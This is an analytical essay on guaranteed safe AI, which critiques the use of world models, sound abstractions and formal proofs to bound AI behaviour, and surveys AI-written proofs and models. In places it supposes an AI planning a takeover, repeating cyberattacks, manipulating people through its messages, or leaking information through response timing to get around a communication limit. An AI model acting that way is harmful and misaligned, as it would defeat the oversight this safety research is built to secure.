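Dalrymple and colleagues point out that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that makes complicated plans and carries them out reliably. If an AI can do that, they argue, it is possible to create sufficiently accurate world models. The argument implies that anyone who thinks the world is too complex to model should also doubt that an AI could plan to take it over.

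This is a good argument against the claim that chaos makes all long-range prediction hopeless. The objections below are this report's own analysis, not a published critic's, and they concern the inference from a successful plan to a safety guarantee.

A planner needs only one plan that succeeds in the actual world, while a verifier has to cover every case the model allows.

Feedback reduces how far ahead a planner must predict accurately. Suppose a robot's position error doubles at every step. An error of 1 mm grows to about a kilometre after 20 steps, so a plan made entirely in advance would fail. If the robot measures its position to within 1 mm at each step and corrects any error it finds, the error never exceeds 2 mm, and the robot only has to predict one step ahead.

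A verifier can use feedback too. The argument that the error stays within 2 mm is a short proof that holds for any length of time. However, it covers only the quantity that the robot measures and corrects. A safety guarantee must also cover side effects that a planner can ignore, such as the robot knocking over a child while staying on course.

An AI could also cause harm reliably without predicting well. If each attempt at a cyberattack has an independent 5% chance of success, 60 attempts have about a 95% chance of at least one success. This doesn't apply to plans that allow only one attempt, so Dalrymple and colleagues' argument is stronger for those. But an AI could also cause harm by accident, for example by starting a bank run, without having an accurate model of banks.

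The gatekeeper doesn't have to assess every plan, because it can reject any plan it cannot prove safe and so confine the AI to the more predictable parts of the world. It still has to bound every relevant outcome of each plan it approves.

A system can perform reliably without a proof that it will, even when its equations are known. In the spacecraft problem from the verification competition, simulations suggest that the neural controller always stays within its speed limit, but no tool has proved it.

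Even if a dangerous AI contained an accurate model of the world, people would have to get the model out in a form they could check. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI may need human-level general intelligence before it can turn all of its own hidden knowledge into readable code, and some researchers think that would be too late. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest having a second AI examine the first one's network instead. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. The model their argument shows to be possible may therefore be one that nobody can audit.

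### What "guaranteed" means if the assumptions may be wrong

Their second general argument is that every strategy for making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. They add that if no world model is accurate enough to ensure that an AI meets some specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by other means.

Regulators and the public can challenge explicit assumptions, and developers can reuse a well-tested model for many AI systems. Dalrymple and colleagues also use bridges to show what theory can add to trial and error. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper understanding of civil engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Better materials and regular inspections presumably helped too.

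Hatfield-Dodds's published objection is that a world model only moves the safety problem elsewhere. A further difficulty, again from this report's own analysis, is that some safety strategies rely less than others on knowing the world. A fire door works wherever the fire starts. Similarly, limiting an AI's permissions or requiring its actions to be reversible can protect against some dangers that nobody listed. These measures also rest on assumptions, such as that someone will notice a problem in time, but those assumptions can be weaker than assuming that a model covers every relevant effect. The measures may not ensure safety, but they can make harm less likely. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves recommend several layers of protection.

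The argument also affects the word "guaranteed". Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of harm is at most δ if the model is right, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε. Harm can happen only if the model is wrong or if the system fails within a correct model, so

P(harm) ≤ δ + ε.

If δ is one in a billion and ε is one in a thousand, the total is about one in a thousand, so making the proof a thousand times stronger would barely reduce it.

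The value of ε must come from evidence about the world. If a model is wrong once in every thousand uses, developers need about 3,000 independent trials for a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once, and rarer errors take proportionally more. This testing also assumes that the trials resemble the situations in which people will use the system, an assumption Dalrymple and colleagues criticise in ordinary AI testing. Their approach can still do better than testing the whole AI system, because scientists can test parts of a model separately, and some parts, such as the laws of electricity, have already passed an enormous number of tests.

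A guarantee of this kind is therefore conditional. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats formal verification as one of several kinds of evidence. In its account, the quality of this evidence depends partly on how well the verified model matches the real system and on whether people can trace the assumptions.

Advocates have not always emphasized the condition. Tegmark and Omohundro write that "the only absolutely trustable information comes from mathematical proof", and Dalrymple subtitled the original plan for the British programme "constructing guaranteed safety". Ammann still promises quantitative guarantees in the 2026 plan, but suggests that for subjects such as climate and macroeconomics, verifiers may have to check models for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model can still be false, as economists found when their formula linking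 unemployment to inflation, which contained no contradiction, failed as soon as people's expectations changed.

### Gödel's completeness theorem

Omohundro's third argument is that any safety property that holds for a system has a formal proof. Tegmark and Omohundro use this argument to support their claim that provable safety is the only path to controllable AI. If a property has no proof, they reason, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find.

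They base this on a theorem about first-order logic, the standard language for stating mathematical axioms. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that if a statement is true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms, it has a finite proof from those axioms. Logicians call these structures "models", but a world model is closer to the axioms themselves.

The following tests are this report's own analysis and don't come from any published critic. They show that the theorem is weaker than the argument requires.

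Suppose the axioms for the braking car allow any braking strength from 6 to 8 m/s², but the real car always brakes at 7. From 21 m/s it stops in 441/14 = 31.5 m, which is within 35 m. Nobody can prove from the axioms that the car stops within 35 m, because they also allow a car that brakes at 6, which needs 36.75 m. The lack of a proof doesn't show that the real car can be made to crash. To prove the claim, the engineers would have to add the axiom that braking is at least 7, which they could learn only by measuring the car.

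The opposite mistake, proving something that is false in the real world, is also possible. If the axioms leave out ice, Gödel's theorem still guarantees a proof that the car stops in time, even though the car would slide. The theorem relates axioms to proofs and doesn't establish whether the axioms describe the world.

Tegmark and Omohundro add that even the largest computers have only finitely many states. This matters because Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent and checkable set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, including some that amount to claims that a program with unlimited memory never does something forbidden. But if a machine is finite and completely described, every safety property either fails in some reachable state or has a proof, since a verifier could in principle check all the states.

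But a complete description of a computer doesn't describe its surroundings. Tegmark and Omohundro note that people can approximate any physical system as a computation. They list bounding the errors of that approximation as an open problem, which the theorem doesn't solve.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee a short proof. A computer with one gigabyte of memory has far too many possible states to check one at a time. Proofs that avoid checking each state are often far shorter, but complexity theory gives a reason to doubt that they always exist. If every true claim that a circuit never outputs "unsafe" for any input had a proof whose length grew only moderately (formally, polynomially) with the size of the circuit, then the problem classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most experts think unlikely.

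Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, and they propose dividing the search into parts. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, candidate proofs that are 100 binary symbols long. If the proof splits into two independent halves of 50 symbols, a search has to cover only 2⁵⁰ + 2⁵⁰ candidates, or about 2 × 10¹⁵. This works only if someone finds a suitable way to split the problem, which is easier when designers have built the system from separate parts.

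A more modest version of Omohundro's argument does not rely on Gödel. Complex systems are unlikely to be safe by accident, so a safe one probably has a reason for being safe that its designers could write down. Tegmark and Omohundro observe that good programmers always have an argument for why their code is correct, and a proof makes that argument precise. Most of the reason may lie in the design for a memory chip or a program, but for an AI that advises people, much of it would have to lie in how those people respond, and the designers may have only past observations as evidence of that.

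## Whether a small, coarse model can be both sound and useful

The more modest plan for guaranteed safe AI depends on coarse models that leave nothing out. Ammann defends such models in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* by distinguishing accuracy from exactness. A model can accurately place a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. That bound is all an engineer needs if the equipment fails at 60 degrees, but if it fails at 40, the bound is still true but doesn't help.

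Researchers call such a bound vacuous. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that "non-vacuous sound (over)approximations are feasible". This is wrong as a statement about all models, since the 36.75 m bound for the braking car was both sound and useful. Hatfield-Dodds presumably means the open settings where advocates say guarantees matter most, and asks to see a demonstration project. Another commenter considers the complaint unfair because it came less than a year after the 2024 paper, while several funded projects were still under way.

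### What makes a small model sound

A sound abstraction allows everything that the full system can do. Write x → x′ if the real system can go from state x to state x′ in one step, and a(x) for the coarse label that the small model gives to x. The small model is sound if

whenever x → x′, also a(x) → a(x′).

Since this holds for each step, every path of the real system, of any length, has a matching path in the small model. If no path in the small model leads from a permitted start to an unsafe label, the real system is safe. A label must count as unsafe if any state it covers is unsafe.

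Suppose a tank holds between 0 and 99 litres, in whole litres. Every minute a pump adds 5 litres if the level is below 50 and removes 5 litres otherwise. The tank starts below 50, and the specification is that it never reaches 60. A small model can replace the 100 levels with three labels: low (0–49), middle (50–59) and high (60–99). After one minute, a low level becomes a level between 5 and 54, and a middle level becomes one between 45 and 54. Both ranges contain only low and middle levels, so a tank that starts low never reaches 60.

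A model with three labels and boundaries at 40 and 80 would be just as small and just as sound, but the proof would fail. The tank reaches 40, which falls under the middle label, and that label would cover both safe levels (40 to 59) and unsafe ones (60 to 79). The usefulness of a coarse model therefore depends on where its boundaries are.

The successful model also allows the tank to stay low forever, which the real tank cannot do. This doesn't matter for the rule about 60 litres, but it means the engineers couldn't use the model to prove that the tank eventually reaches 50 litres.

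Dalrymple and colleagues give a definition that includes probabilities. Let f be the real system's rule, which turns each state into a probability distribution over next states. Let g be the small model's rule, and let a link each real state to one or more coarse ones. The abstraction is sound if

f ; a ⪯ a ; g,

where the semicolon means "followed by" and ⪯ means roughly "allows no more than". Taking a real step and then describing the result coarsely must give nothing that the small model does not already allow from the coarse description of the starting state.

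### A sum that never changes

One problem in the 2026 verification competition shows how well a small model can work. The Robertson reaction involves three chemicals with concentrations x, y and z:

ẋ = −αx + βyz
ẏ = αx − βyz − γy²
ż = γy²

The reaction starts with x at 1 and the others at 0. Its speeds differ enormously, since α is 0.4 while γ reaches ten million in the hardest of three versions. A numerical tool has to take very small steps to track the fastest part. Geretti and colleagues asked each tool to follow the reaction for 40 time units and then bound the sum x + y + z to within 0.00001.

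The four numerical tools took between 25 and 6,432 seconds, depending on the tool and the version, and needed from 10,000 to about 320,000 steps. The theorem prover KeYmaera X took 0.2 seconds. Its proof holds for all three versions, and for any values of α, β and γ, with no uncertainty in the sum.

When the three equations are added, every term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum of the concentrations stays exactly constant. A model with the single variable s = x + y + z and the rule ṡ = 0 is therefore a sound abstraction of the whole reaction. The numerical tools add a small margin of error at each step when they enclose the three concentrations, and these margins do not cancel as the terms do.

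The comparison favours the theorem prover in two ways. The competition problem was about the quantity that stays constant, so nobody had to search for an invariant. The numerical tools also computed ranges for x, y and z, which the sum alone doesn't provide.

The constant sum can still be used to bound y. None of the concentrations can become negative, so x can never exceed 1. The rate of change of y is then at most α − γy², which is zero or less once y reaches √(α/γ). Since y starts at zero, it can never exceed that value, which is 0.02 in the mildest version and 0.0002 in the hardest. If y were a poison with a safe limit of 0.05, these few lines of algebra would prove the reaction safe. But no such shortcut gives the amount of x that remains after 40 time units, so a tool has to follow the reaction to find it.

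The sum is constant because the reaction only turns one chemical into another. If an unknown inflow added at most 0.01 per time unit, the sum could reach 1.4 by the end. This bound is looser but perhaps still useful.

Society has conserved quantities too, though they rarely settle questions about safety. For example, a payment between two accounts leaves the total amount of money unchanged, but the total doesn't show whether a particular bank can pay its depositors.

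### How bounds widen

Most quantities are not conserved, and uncertainty about them can grow quickly. Suppose an online service has 1,000 users, and we know only that the number grows by between 4% and 6% a month. After a year it will have between about 1,600 and 2,010 users. After 100 months it will have between about 50,500 and 339,000, so the highest forecast is 6.7 times the lowest. The ratio after n months is (1.06/1.04)ⁿ.

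Whether this range is too wide depends on the specification. Engineers who build the service for 400,000 users can prove that it won't be overloaded within 100 months. If they build it for 200,000, they can't prove this, although the service would cope with any steady growth rate up to about 5.4%. Measuring the growth rate more precisely would narrow the range, but to keep the highest forecast within 10% of the lowest after 100 months, the engineers would have to know the rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

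A stronger assumption would narrow the range without any new measurement. Suppose growth each month is equally likely to be 4% or 6%, independently of every other month. High and low months then mostly cancel out, and 95% of futures fall in a range whose top is only about 1.5 times its bottom. But real booms and slumps last for many months, and if growth might stay at 6% throughout, the wide range is the correct one. Much of a probabilistic model's apparent precision can come from independence assumptions like this one.

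Bounds widen even faster in chaotic systems such as the weather, while stable systems pull different starting points together. The method of calculation can also widen bounds. On the competition's enzyme model, which is stable, two sound tools, JuliaReach and DynIbex, started from the same region, 0.2 wide in every variable. Geretti and colleagues report that JuliaReach's final range for one variable was 0.031 wide, while DynIbex's was 2.07 wide. The true range can be no wider than JuliaReach's, so nearly all of the width in DynIbex's result came from its calculations. Better tools can remove this extra width, but not the uncertainty about the growth rate.

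### Ranges of probabilities

If a small model merges several situations, averaging their probabilities is unsound. Suppose a car's emergency stop fails once in 1,000 attempts on dry roads and once in ten on ice, and a tenth of days are icy. Averaging gives a failure rate of about 1.1%, but the true rate on an icy day is about nine times that. A model that instead gives a range from 0.1% to 10% is sound, because the range includes the true rate for both road conditions.

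*Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the error from averaging can be arbitrarily large in either direction. In one of its counterexamples, the highest possible chance of reaching a certain state is 60%, but the averaged model gives 50%. In another, the averaged model gives 100%, which is too high. An underestimate would be dangerous if the state were an accident. The paper also proves that a model with ranges of probabilities gives valid upper and lower limits.

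Such a model is a form of imprecise probability, which replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) divides a system's states into cells. For each cell and action, the model gives a set of distributions over the next cell, and it is sound if this set includes the true distribution for every state in the cell. The verifier assumes that an adversary picks the worst distribution from the set at every step. For instance, if the chance of failure is between 1% and 3% at each step, the probability that a system gets through ten steps is between 74% and 90%, and the probability that it gets through 100 steps is between 5% and 37%.

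Researchers can sometimes tighten these limits without using more cells. Gracia and Lahijanian give an example in which one outcome in five takes the system into one of two neighbouring cells, but which one is unknown. If the model gives each cell a separate probability range, both ranges run from 0 to 1/5. The adversary can then set both probabilities to zero, although the real system must enter one of the two cells at least a fifth of the time. Gracia and Lahijanian instead assign the 1/5 probability to the pair and let the adversary choose only between its members. They prove that, for the same division into cells, this gives tighter guarantees than separate ranges do.

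The work closest to what guaranteed safe AI needs is *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026), which learns the ranges from data. It assumes that the system's equations and noise distribution are unknown. It uses many observed transitions from one state to the next to compute ranges that hold, with a chosen level of confidence, for every state in a cell. Alessandro Abate co-authored both this paper and the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI.

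The method estimates the change in each variable separately. If four variables each have 20 intervals, there are 160,000 cells. An ordinary model may need a probability range for every possible next cell, which means up to 160,000 ranges for each cell and action. The separate estimates need only 80. Compared with a leading alternative, the method used up to 23 times less memory and could guarantee success rates up to 25 percentage points higher. But the verifier still has to work through all 160,000 cells, and with ten such variables there would be about ten trillion.

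The largest system tested is a robot moving on a flat surface, described by four variables. Verification tools can handle far larger systems when given the equations, so learning a certified model from data is much harder than checking one that engineers have written.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions that the data do not establish. The noise in each variable must be independent of the noise in the others, and the observations must be independent samples from one fixed distribution. The guarantee also requires a known Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the outcome can change when the starting state or the control input changes slightly. An engineer can often work out such a bound for a robot, whose motors have a maximum force. Nobody has one for how people respond to a message, where adding the word "not" can reverse what the reader does.

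### The chance that the model is wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by including uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. Their bound over n steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the maximum chance of a model error at each step. If ε is 0.001, the bound falls to 37% after 1,000 steps, and keeping it at 99% requires an ε of about 0.00001. Those 1,000 steps cover 17 minutes if each lasts a second, or about six weeks if each lasts an hour.

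The 37% figure is a lower limit and does not mean harm is likely. A model can be wrong in harmless ways, such as when a car's brakes are stronger than its engineers assumed.

The formula also requires ε to limit the risk of error at every step, given that the model has been right so far. If ε is only the average risk per step, the safe bound is 1 − nε, because the errors may be distributed unfavourably. After 1,000 steps, this bound is 99% if ε is 0.00001 but zero if ε is 0.001.

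It is hard to see how anyone could establish such a small ε for most of the world. Rarer errors take proportionally more trials to rule out, and an ε of 0.00001 requires about 300,000. A machine that acts once a second completes that many in three and a half days, but testing a model of an economy that moves forward one day at a time would take more than 800 years. Consecutive steps are also rarely independent, so millions of steps from a car driven all summer provide no data about driving on ice.

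A statistical confidence level can't replace ε. In the method of Nazeri and colleagues, it covers the chance that the sample was unlucky, but not the chance that the noise wasn't independent or that the system has changed since the data was collected.

Testing can therefore support a small ε for components that act often and in similar conditions, such as sensors and motors. For rare events in societies, ε will mostly be a matter of expert judgement, and the guarantee will be only as good as that judgement. Dalrymple and colleagues consider it an advantage that the guarantee weakens when the model is less reliable. Weakening the guarantee is more honest than ignoring the problem, but a model of people may then guarantee very little.

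### People who might do anything

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people nondeterministically. The model then specifies a set of possible behaviours, each of which can involve chance, and doesn't have to predict which one a person will follow. Auditors can still read such a model. But the verifier may approve an action only if it is safe for every behaviour in the set, so adding behaviours can only reduce the range of actions the AI may take.

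Suppose the braking car, which is 4 m long and brakes at 6 m/s², drives at a steady speed down a street where someone is standing one metre from its lane. The model allows this person to stand still or move in any direction at up to 2.5 m/s, so the person could reach the lane in 0.4 seconds. The specification forbids any contact between the car and the person.

At speed v, the car needs v²/12 metres to stop. Once it is too close to stop, its whole length has to be past the person before the 0.4 seconds are up. It would have to cover v²/12 + 4 metres in that time, but it covers only 0.4v metres, which is less at every speed. The verifier will therefore never let the car pass, so the model, though sound, makes driving in towns impossible.

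The engineers could remove some behaviours from the model by assuming that nobody steps out when a car is too close to stop. The proof would then permit normal driving, but small children sometimes violate that assumption. The engineers could instead estimate how often people step out and settle for a limit on the probability of an accident, but this requires good data and reintroduces the problem of establishing ε. They could also put up a railing, changing the street to make the restricted model true. This is often the most reliable option, but it works only where people are willing to change their surroundings.

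If the set contains everything people could physically do, even switching the AI off may fail the check. Someone could always hurt someone else, so no option satisfies a rule that nobody may come to harm. The specification therefore has to cover only harm that the AI causes. Dalrymple and colleagues point to theoretical definitions of harm and causation, but accept that neither is easy to formalise in general.

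Large groups are easier to model than individuals if their members act independently. Suppose each of a million households has a 10% chance of boiling a kettle in a given minute. A model that only lists possibilities allows anything from no kettles to a million. A model that uses the probabilities and assumes independence puts the number between 99,400 and 100,600 about 95% of the time, a range a power company can plan for. Ammann similarly accepts that guaranteed safe AI is less suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions, unless something like the law of large numbers averages them out.

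The smoothing fails when people act together, for example at the end of a popular television programme. An AI system that sends every household the same message could have the same effect. The independence assumption is therefore least reliable when the system being verified can influence everyone at once.

### Can anyone bound human psychology?

Ammann intends guaranteed safe AI for systems that may be able to model and exploit human psychology. A commenter who generally favours formal verification asked "how one produces a sound overapproximation of human psychology", and strongly expected that the approach could not handle such systems. The commenter suspected that the proposal meant either not building them or using them only for tasks with formally checkable answers. In the second case, the commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work those tasks make up.

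Another commenter sketched an answer that avoids modelling the mind. It assumes that nobody can manipulate a person with fewer than N bits of information, and limits how much the AI can communicate.

The limit comes from a proposal in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The verifier would require a proof that the AI's answer is the only correct one. The AI could then either give that answer or decline, so each use would convey at most one bit of its own choosing. Over 20 uses, it could produce about a million patterns of answering and declining. By comparison, an ordinary chatbot choosing 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can convey up to about 16,600 bits.

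The commenter who sketched this answer listed several problems with it. Nobody knows a safe value of N. The safe value probably depends on the period over which the bits are sent, because 1,000 hostile bits in a minute could do more damage than the same number spread over a year. The AI might also leak information through how long it takes to answer or how much energy it uses. Drugs and diseases affect people's minds too, and would need separate proofs.

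Another difficulty is that few practical problems have only one correct answer. Many bridge designs meet the same safety standard, for instance. Engineers could ask for the cheapest one, but someone would then have to prove that no cheaper design meets the standard, which is usually much harder than checking a single design. Ammann suggests relaxing the requirement for a single correct answer where necessary, and limiting how much information the choice between correct answers can carry.

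This design is reasonable for an AI that solves formal problems, although its soundness depends on a number nobody has measured. It doesn't work for an AI that writes, teaches or gives advice, because people use such an AI for the information it chooses to provide. No one in the discussion offered a sound model of psychology that would allow these uses.

### How much biology a DNA check needs

The dispute over DNA synthesis shows how much a model can shrink when it has to answer a coarser question, and what it can then no longer predict. Dickson's whole-body simulation was meant to give precise predictions. Ammann agrees that such predictions, like how many times an infected person will cough, would take an impossible amount of measurement and computation. Guaranteeing that a virus cannot infect people at all is simpler, because a virus has to get into human cells to infect them.

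Ammann would therefore compare each protein that the virus's genes encode with each protein on the surface of human cells. For each pair, a model of a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres would show whether the viral protein could help the virus enter the cell. If no pair allows entry, the virus cannot infect anyone. Comparing 30 viral proteins with 3,000 human ones would take 90,000 small simulations, none of which would involve a whole cell or body.

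The test errs on the side of safety because it rejects anything that might enter a cell, regardless of what it would do there. Ammann accepts that the test would therefore rule out some helpful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work, and that a test based on binding alone would also reject many useful drugs.

Ammann proposes a second stage to recover some of these. Scientists would build a collection of antibodies that neutralise each suspicious protein, and synthesis machines would refuse only the sequences for which no antibody works. Hospitals would make the antibodies when needed, and a monitoring network would check the environment for the proteins. Ammann says this is too hard for current technology. It would also make the guarantee depend on detecting the virus and getting antibodies to exposed people in time, whereas a proof that a virus cannot enter cells holds whatever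 people do later.

Even the first stage is not yet sound. Each small simulation would need a certified limit on its error, so that it never misses a pair that allows entry. Checking pairs separately could also miss a virus that needs two proteins at once.

The test also covers only one route to harm. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a broader specification for DNA synthesis that requires a machine to reject sequences that could help produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances harmful to human health. Many toxins do not need a virus to carry them into cells, and some dangerous bacteria live outside cells. The specification also requires the machine to accept sequences that are likely to benefit health, so a machine that refused every order would fail it.

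A machine that relies on a list can avoid modelling most of the biology. It could refuse everything that is not on an approved list, as Omohundro suggests, or refuse only known pathogens. The table compares these options with the two extremes of the dispute.

| Check | What the model has to contain | Harmless work it blocks | Harm it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-body simulation | Every relevant process in the body | Very little, if the simulation is exact | Harm to crops, livestock or ecosystems |
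| Cell-entry test | How viral proteins interact with the surface of human cells | Some gene therapies and drugs | Toxins, bacteria outside cells, harm to crops or livestock |
| Cell-entry test with antibodies | The same, and an antibody for each suspicious protein | Useful proteins that no antibody can neutralise | The same, and outbreaks that spread faster than treatment |
| Approved list | The list | Everything that nobody has reviewed | Mistakes by the reviewers |
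| List of known pathogens | The list | Very little | Anything new |

A guarantee therefore does not require a whole-body simulation, contrary to Dickson's claim. But each simpler check blocks useful work or leaves out some harms, and the approved list leaves the hardest question, whether a sequence is safe, to a committee instead of the proof. This may be a good arrangement, because many researchers order well-known sequences and a committee can review new ones without rushing. It would be a poor fit for an AI system meant to design new medicines.

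### A good simulator with no guarantee

A model can also be useful without being sound. Google DeepMind trained a robot entirely in simulation to play table tennis. According to Ammann, the hardest part to simulate was the ball's contact with the soft rubber on the bat. The developers modelled the rubber with three extra springs fitted to data, rather than simulating its real physics. This was good enough for the robot to beat most people.

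Nobody has certified a limit on the substitute's error. This hardly matters for winning matches, since the robot loses only a few points if the spring model is wrong about one shot in 100. But a proof has to cover that shot too, because it might hurt someone. Ammann notes that a runtime monitor could detect when the real ball departs from the simulation and hand control to a backup.

However, the safety proof doesn't have to use the same model. Suppose the robot is fixed to the floor, its arm can reach 1.5 m, and a barrier keeps people at least 3 m away. The arm cannot hit anyone, however the rubber behaves. This second model has almost no detail, but it is sound as long as the bolts and the barrier hold. It doesn't cover a ball or a broken bat flying off, which would also need a limit on speed. The developers can therefore use an accurate, uncertified model to make the robot play well and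 a crude, sound one to keep people safe. Ammann recommends a similar separation, in which the safety specification defines only the states the system must avoid, and performance is a separate requirement.

Separating a robot from people works because the robot can do its job without touching them. An AI that gives medical advice has no equivalent barrier, because it can help patients only by influencing what they do. A sound model for that system has to distinguish good influence from bad, which requires much of the detail a coarse model leaves out.

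## Whether AI can write and check the models

Writing a model detailed enough for a useful proof would take people a long time, and advocates of guaranteed safe AI expect AI systems to do much of the work. That work includes finding proofs, writing formal models, writing specifications, and showing that a model fits the world. By late 2026 AI systems had found proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for more than a century. The evidence that they can write world models is weaker and comes largely from games. Showing that a model fits the world requires measurements as well as reasoning.

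### Finding proofs

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof took months of expert-guided work with Claude. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only the code.

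In August, Claude had also begun to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that this took 11 days and that Claude worked largely on its own. People wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem. The result has 13 million lines and draws on about 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, so Claude was formalising a known result, whereas the Riemann proof was new mathematics.

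Proofs about software are closer to what a verifier needs. In a November 2025 talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported results on "vericoding", in which a person writes a formal specification and an AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets it. AI models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Dafny uses an automatic solver for many proof steps, which partly explains its higher score.

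Tegmark said that success on the easier task of proving existing programs correct had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. The 96% includes every program that at least one of the models proved. The best single model proved about 89%, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

Scores have risen a great deal since that talk. The later figures in the table come from *WybeCoder* (2026) for Verina, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) for CLEVER, and *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) for VeriContest.

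| Benchmark | What the AI has to do | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Complete the proof of an existing program | 68% | 89% (best single model) |
| Verina | Write a program and prove it correct in Lean | 15% | 55%, with a small computing budget |
| CLEVER | Write a specification, a program and proofs in Lean | 1 of 161 | 59 of 161 |
| VeriContest | Prove that a Rust program meets its specification | 14% | 100% |

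The VeriContest results are not directly comparable. In the earlier test, GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each proof, in a language called Verus. Serbanuta and colleagues, who built the verifier they were testing, had Claude Opus 5.5 write its proofs in Lean and let it revise them after errors, though 71% passed their first official check. They also ran the benchmark's original Verus test on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, and Opus 5.5 failed on only one.

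The complete run covered 1,325 theorems about 1,007 short programs. It took 35 hours and cost $1,792, with a median of $1.20 per proof. In a second run, a cheaper model tried every theorem first, and Opus 5.5 tried only the ones it failed to prove. This run also proved every theorem, at a recorded cost of $643.

Much of the work in such proofs is finding invariants. For example, one program in the benchmark reverses the digits of a number. Given 123, it goes through the steps below.

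| Digits left | Answer so far |
|---|---|
| 123 | 0 |
| 12 | 3 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 0 | 321 |

The invariant is that reversing the remaining digits and appending them to the answer so far always gives 321. Claude found it and wrote the proof in about two minutes. The benchmark's own proof, which Claude had not seen, uses essentially the same invariant.

AI can therefore reduce the expert labour needed to find invariants and write proofs, which has long held back formal verification. It might also help with physical systems. In the 2026 verification competition, for example, KeYmaera X had no suitable invariant for the seven-variable enzyme model. An AI might find one, if a usable one exists.

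AI can't remove the worst-case limits on computation. Reachability for hybrid automata is still undecidable, and some true statements about a large system may have no short proof. These limits apply to whole classes of problems, so they don't show that any particular problem is hard. The Riemann hypothesis has a proof that fits in 17 million lines, but nobody can promise that a safety claim about a world model has a proof that short.

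### Certificates that an AI learns

For some systems, a conventional proof may be impractical to find. For a neural network that controls a power grid, for example, Ammann suggests using a neural certificate to prove that the grid stays stable. A certificate is a mathematical object whose existence implies the property that engineers want, and checking one takes much less computation than finding it.

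A small example shows why. Take a system with two variables that changes according to

ẋ = −x + y
ẏ = −x − y.

Let V = x² + y², the squared distance from the resting point at zero. Its rate of change is 2x(−x + y) + 2y(−x − y), which simplifies to −2V. V therefore shrinks wherever the system starts, so the system never moves farther from that point. Engineers call V a Lyapunov function. Someone has to come up with V, but checking that it works takes only a line of algebra.

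For a complicated system, engineers can train a neural network to serve as V. They adjust the network until its output falls at every state in a sample. A verifier then looks for a state where the output does not fall. If it finds one, the engineers add that state to the sample and train again. They don't have to trust the training, because the verifier rejects a bad certificate.

The check becomes harder in high dimensions because it must also cover the states between the samples. Suppose V falls at a rate of at least 0.1 at each tested state, and this rate changes by at most 10 per unit of distance. Each test then covers only states within 0.01 of the tested state. If every variable ranges from −1 to 1, the verifier needs 100 test points per variable, so the total number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it does for grid methods.

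Better checkers bound the network's output over a whole region and divide the region only where the bound is too loose. This often saves a lot of work, but in the worst case the number of pieces still grows exponentially. Linear systems are much easier to check. If V is a sum of squares and products of the variables, as in the example, the work grows roughly with the cube of the dimension, so a check with 1,000 variables takes a few billion arithmetic operations, or about a second on an ordinary computer.

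Certificates can be polynomials instead of neural networks, like the ones PRoTECT found for the enzyme model. Any certificate is only as reliable as the equations it is based on, so engineers still need a way to get an accurate model.

### Models of worlds with known rules

Ammann argued in 2025 that AI could soon help to write formal models, and cited WorldCoder as one piece of evidence. Tang, Key and Ellis tested this agent on grid puzzles such as Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes (*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, 2024). The agent takes some actions and records what happens. GPT-4 then writes a Python program that predicts the next state from the current state and the action. If the program gets a recorded step wrong, GPT-4 receives that step and tries again, for up to 50 rounds.

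The method could produce programs of more than 150 lines. But the puzzles were deterministic and had few variables, and the agent could observe everything in them. WorldCoder is also designed to favor models in which the agent can reach its goal, to encourage exploration. A model for a safety proof should instead allow for any harm that the evidence hasn't ruled out.

Later systems handle chance and hidden information. *Code World Model* (2026) describes one by Aidan Curtis and colleagues in which a language model helps write probabilistic programs for settings that the agent can only partly observe. The system needs to learn the hidden facts afterwards, which is easy in a card game, where players can turn over their cards, but a person's intentions may never be revealed.

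In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a language model the written rules of ten games and a few recorded matches. The model wrote correct programs for all five games in which players can see everything. Its program for gin rummy, where players hide their cards, predicted only 79% of test transitions correctly, and its code for guessing the hidden cards agreed with the evidence about 52% of the time.

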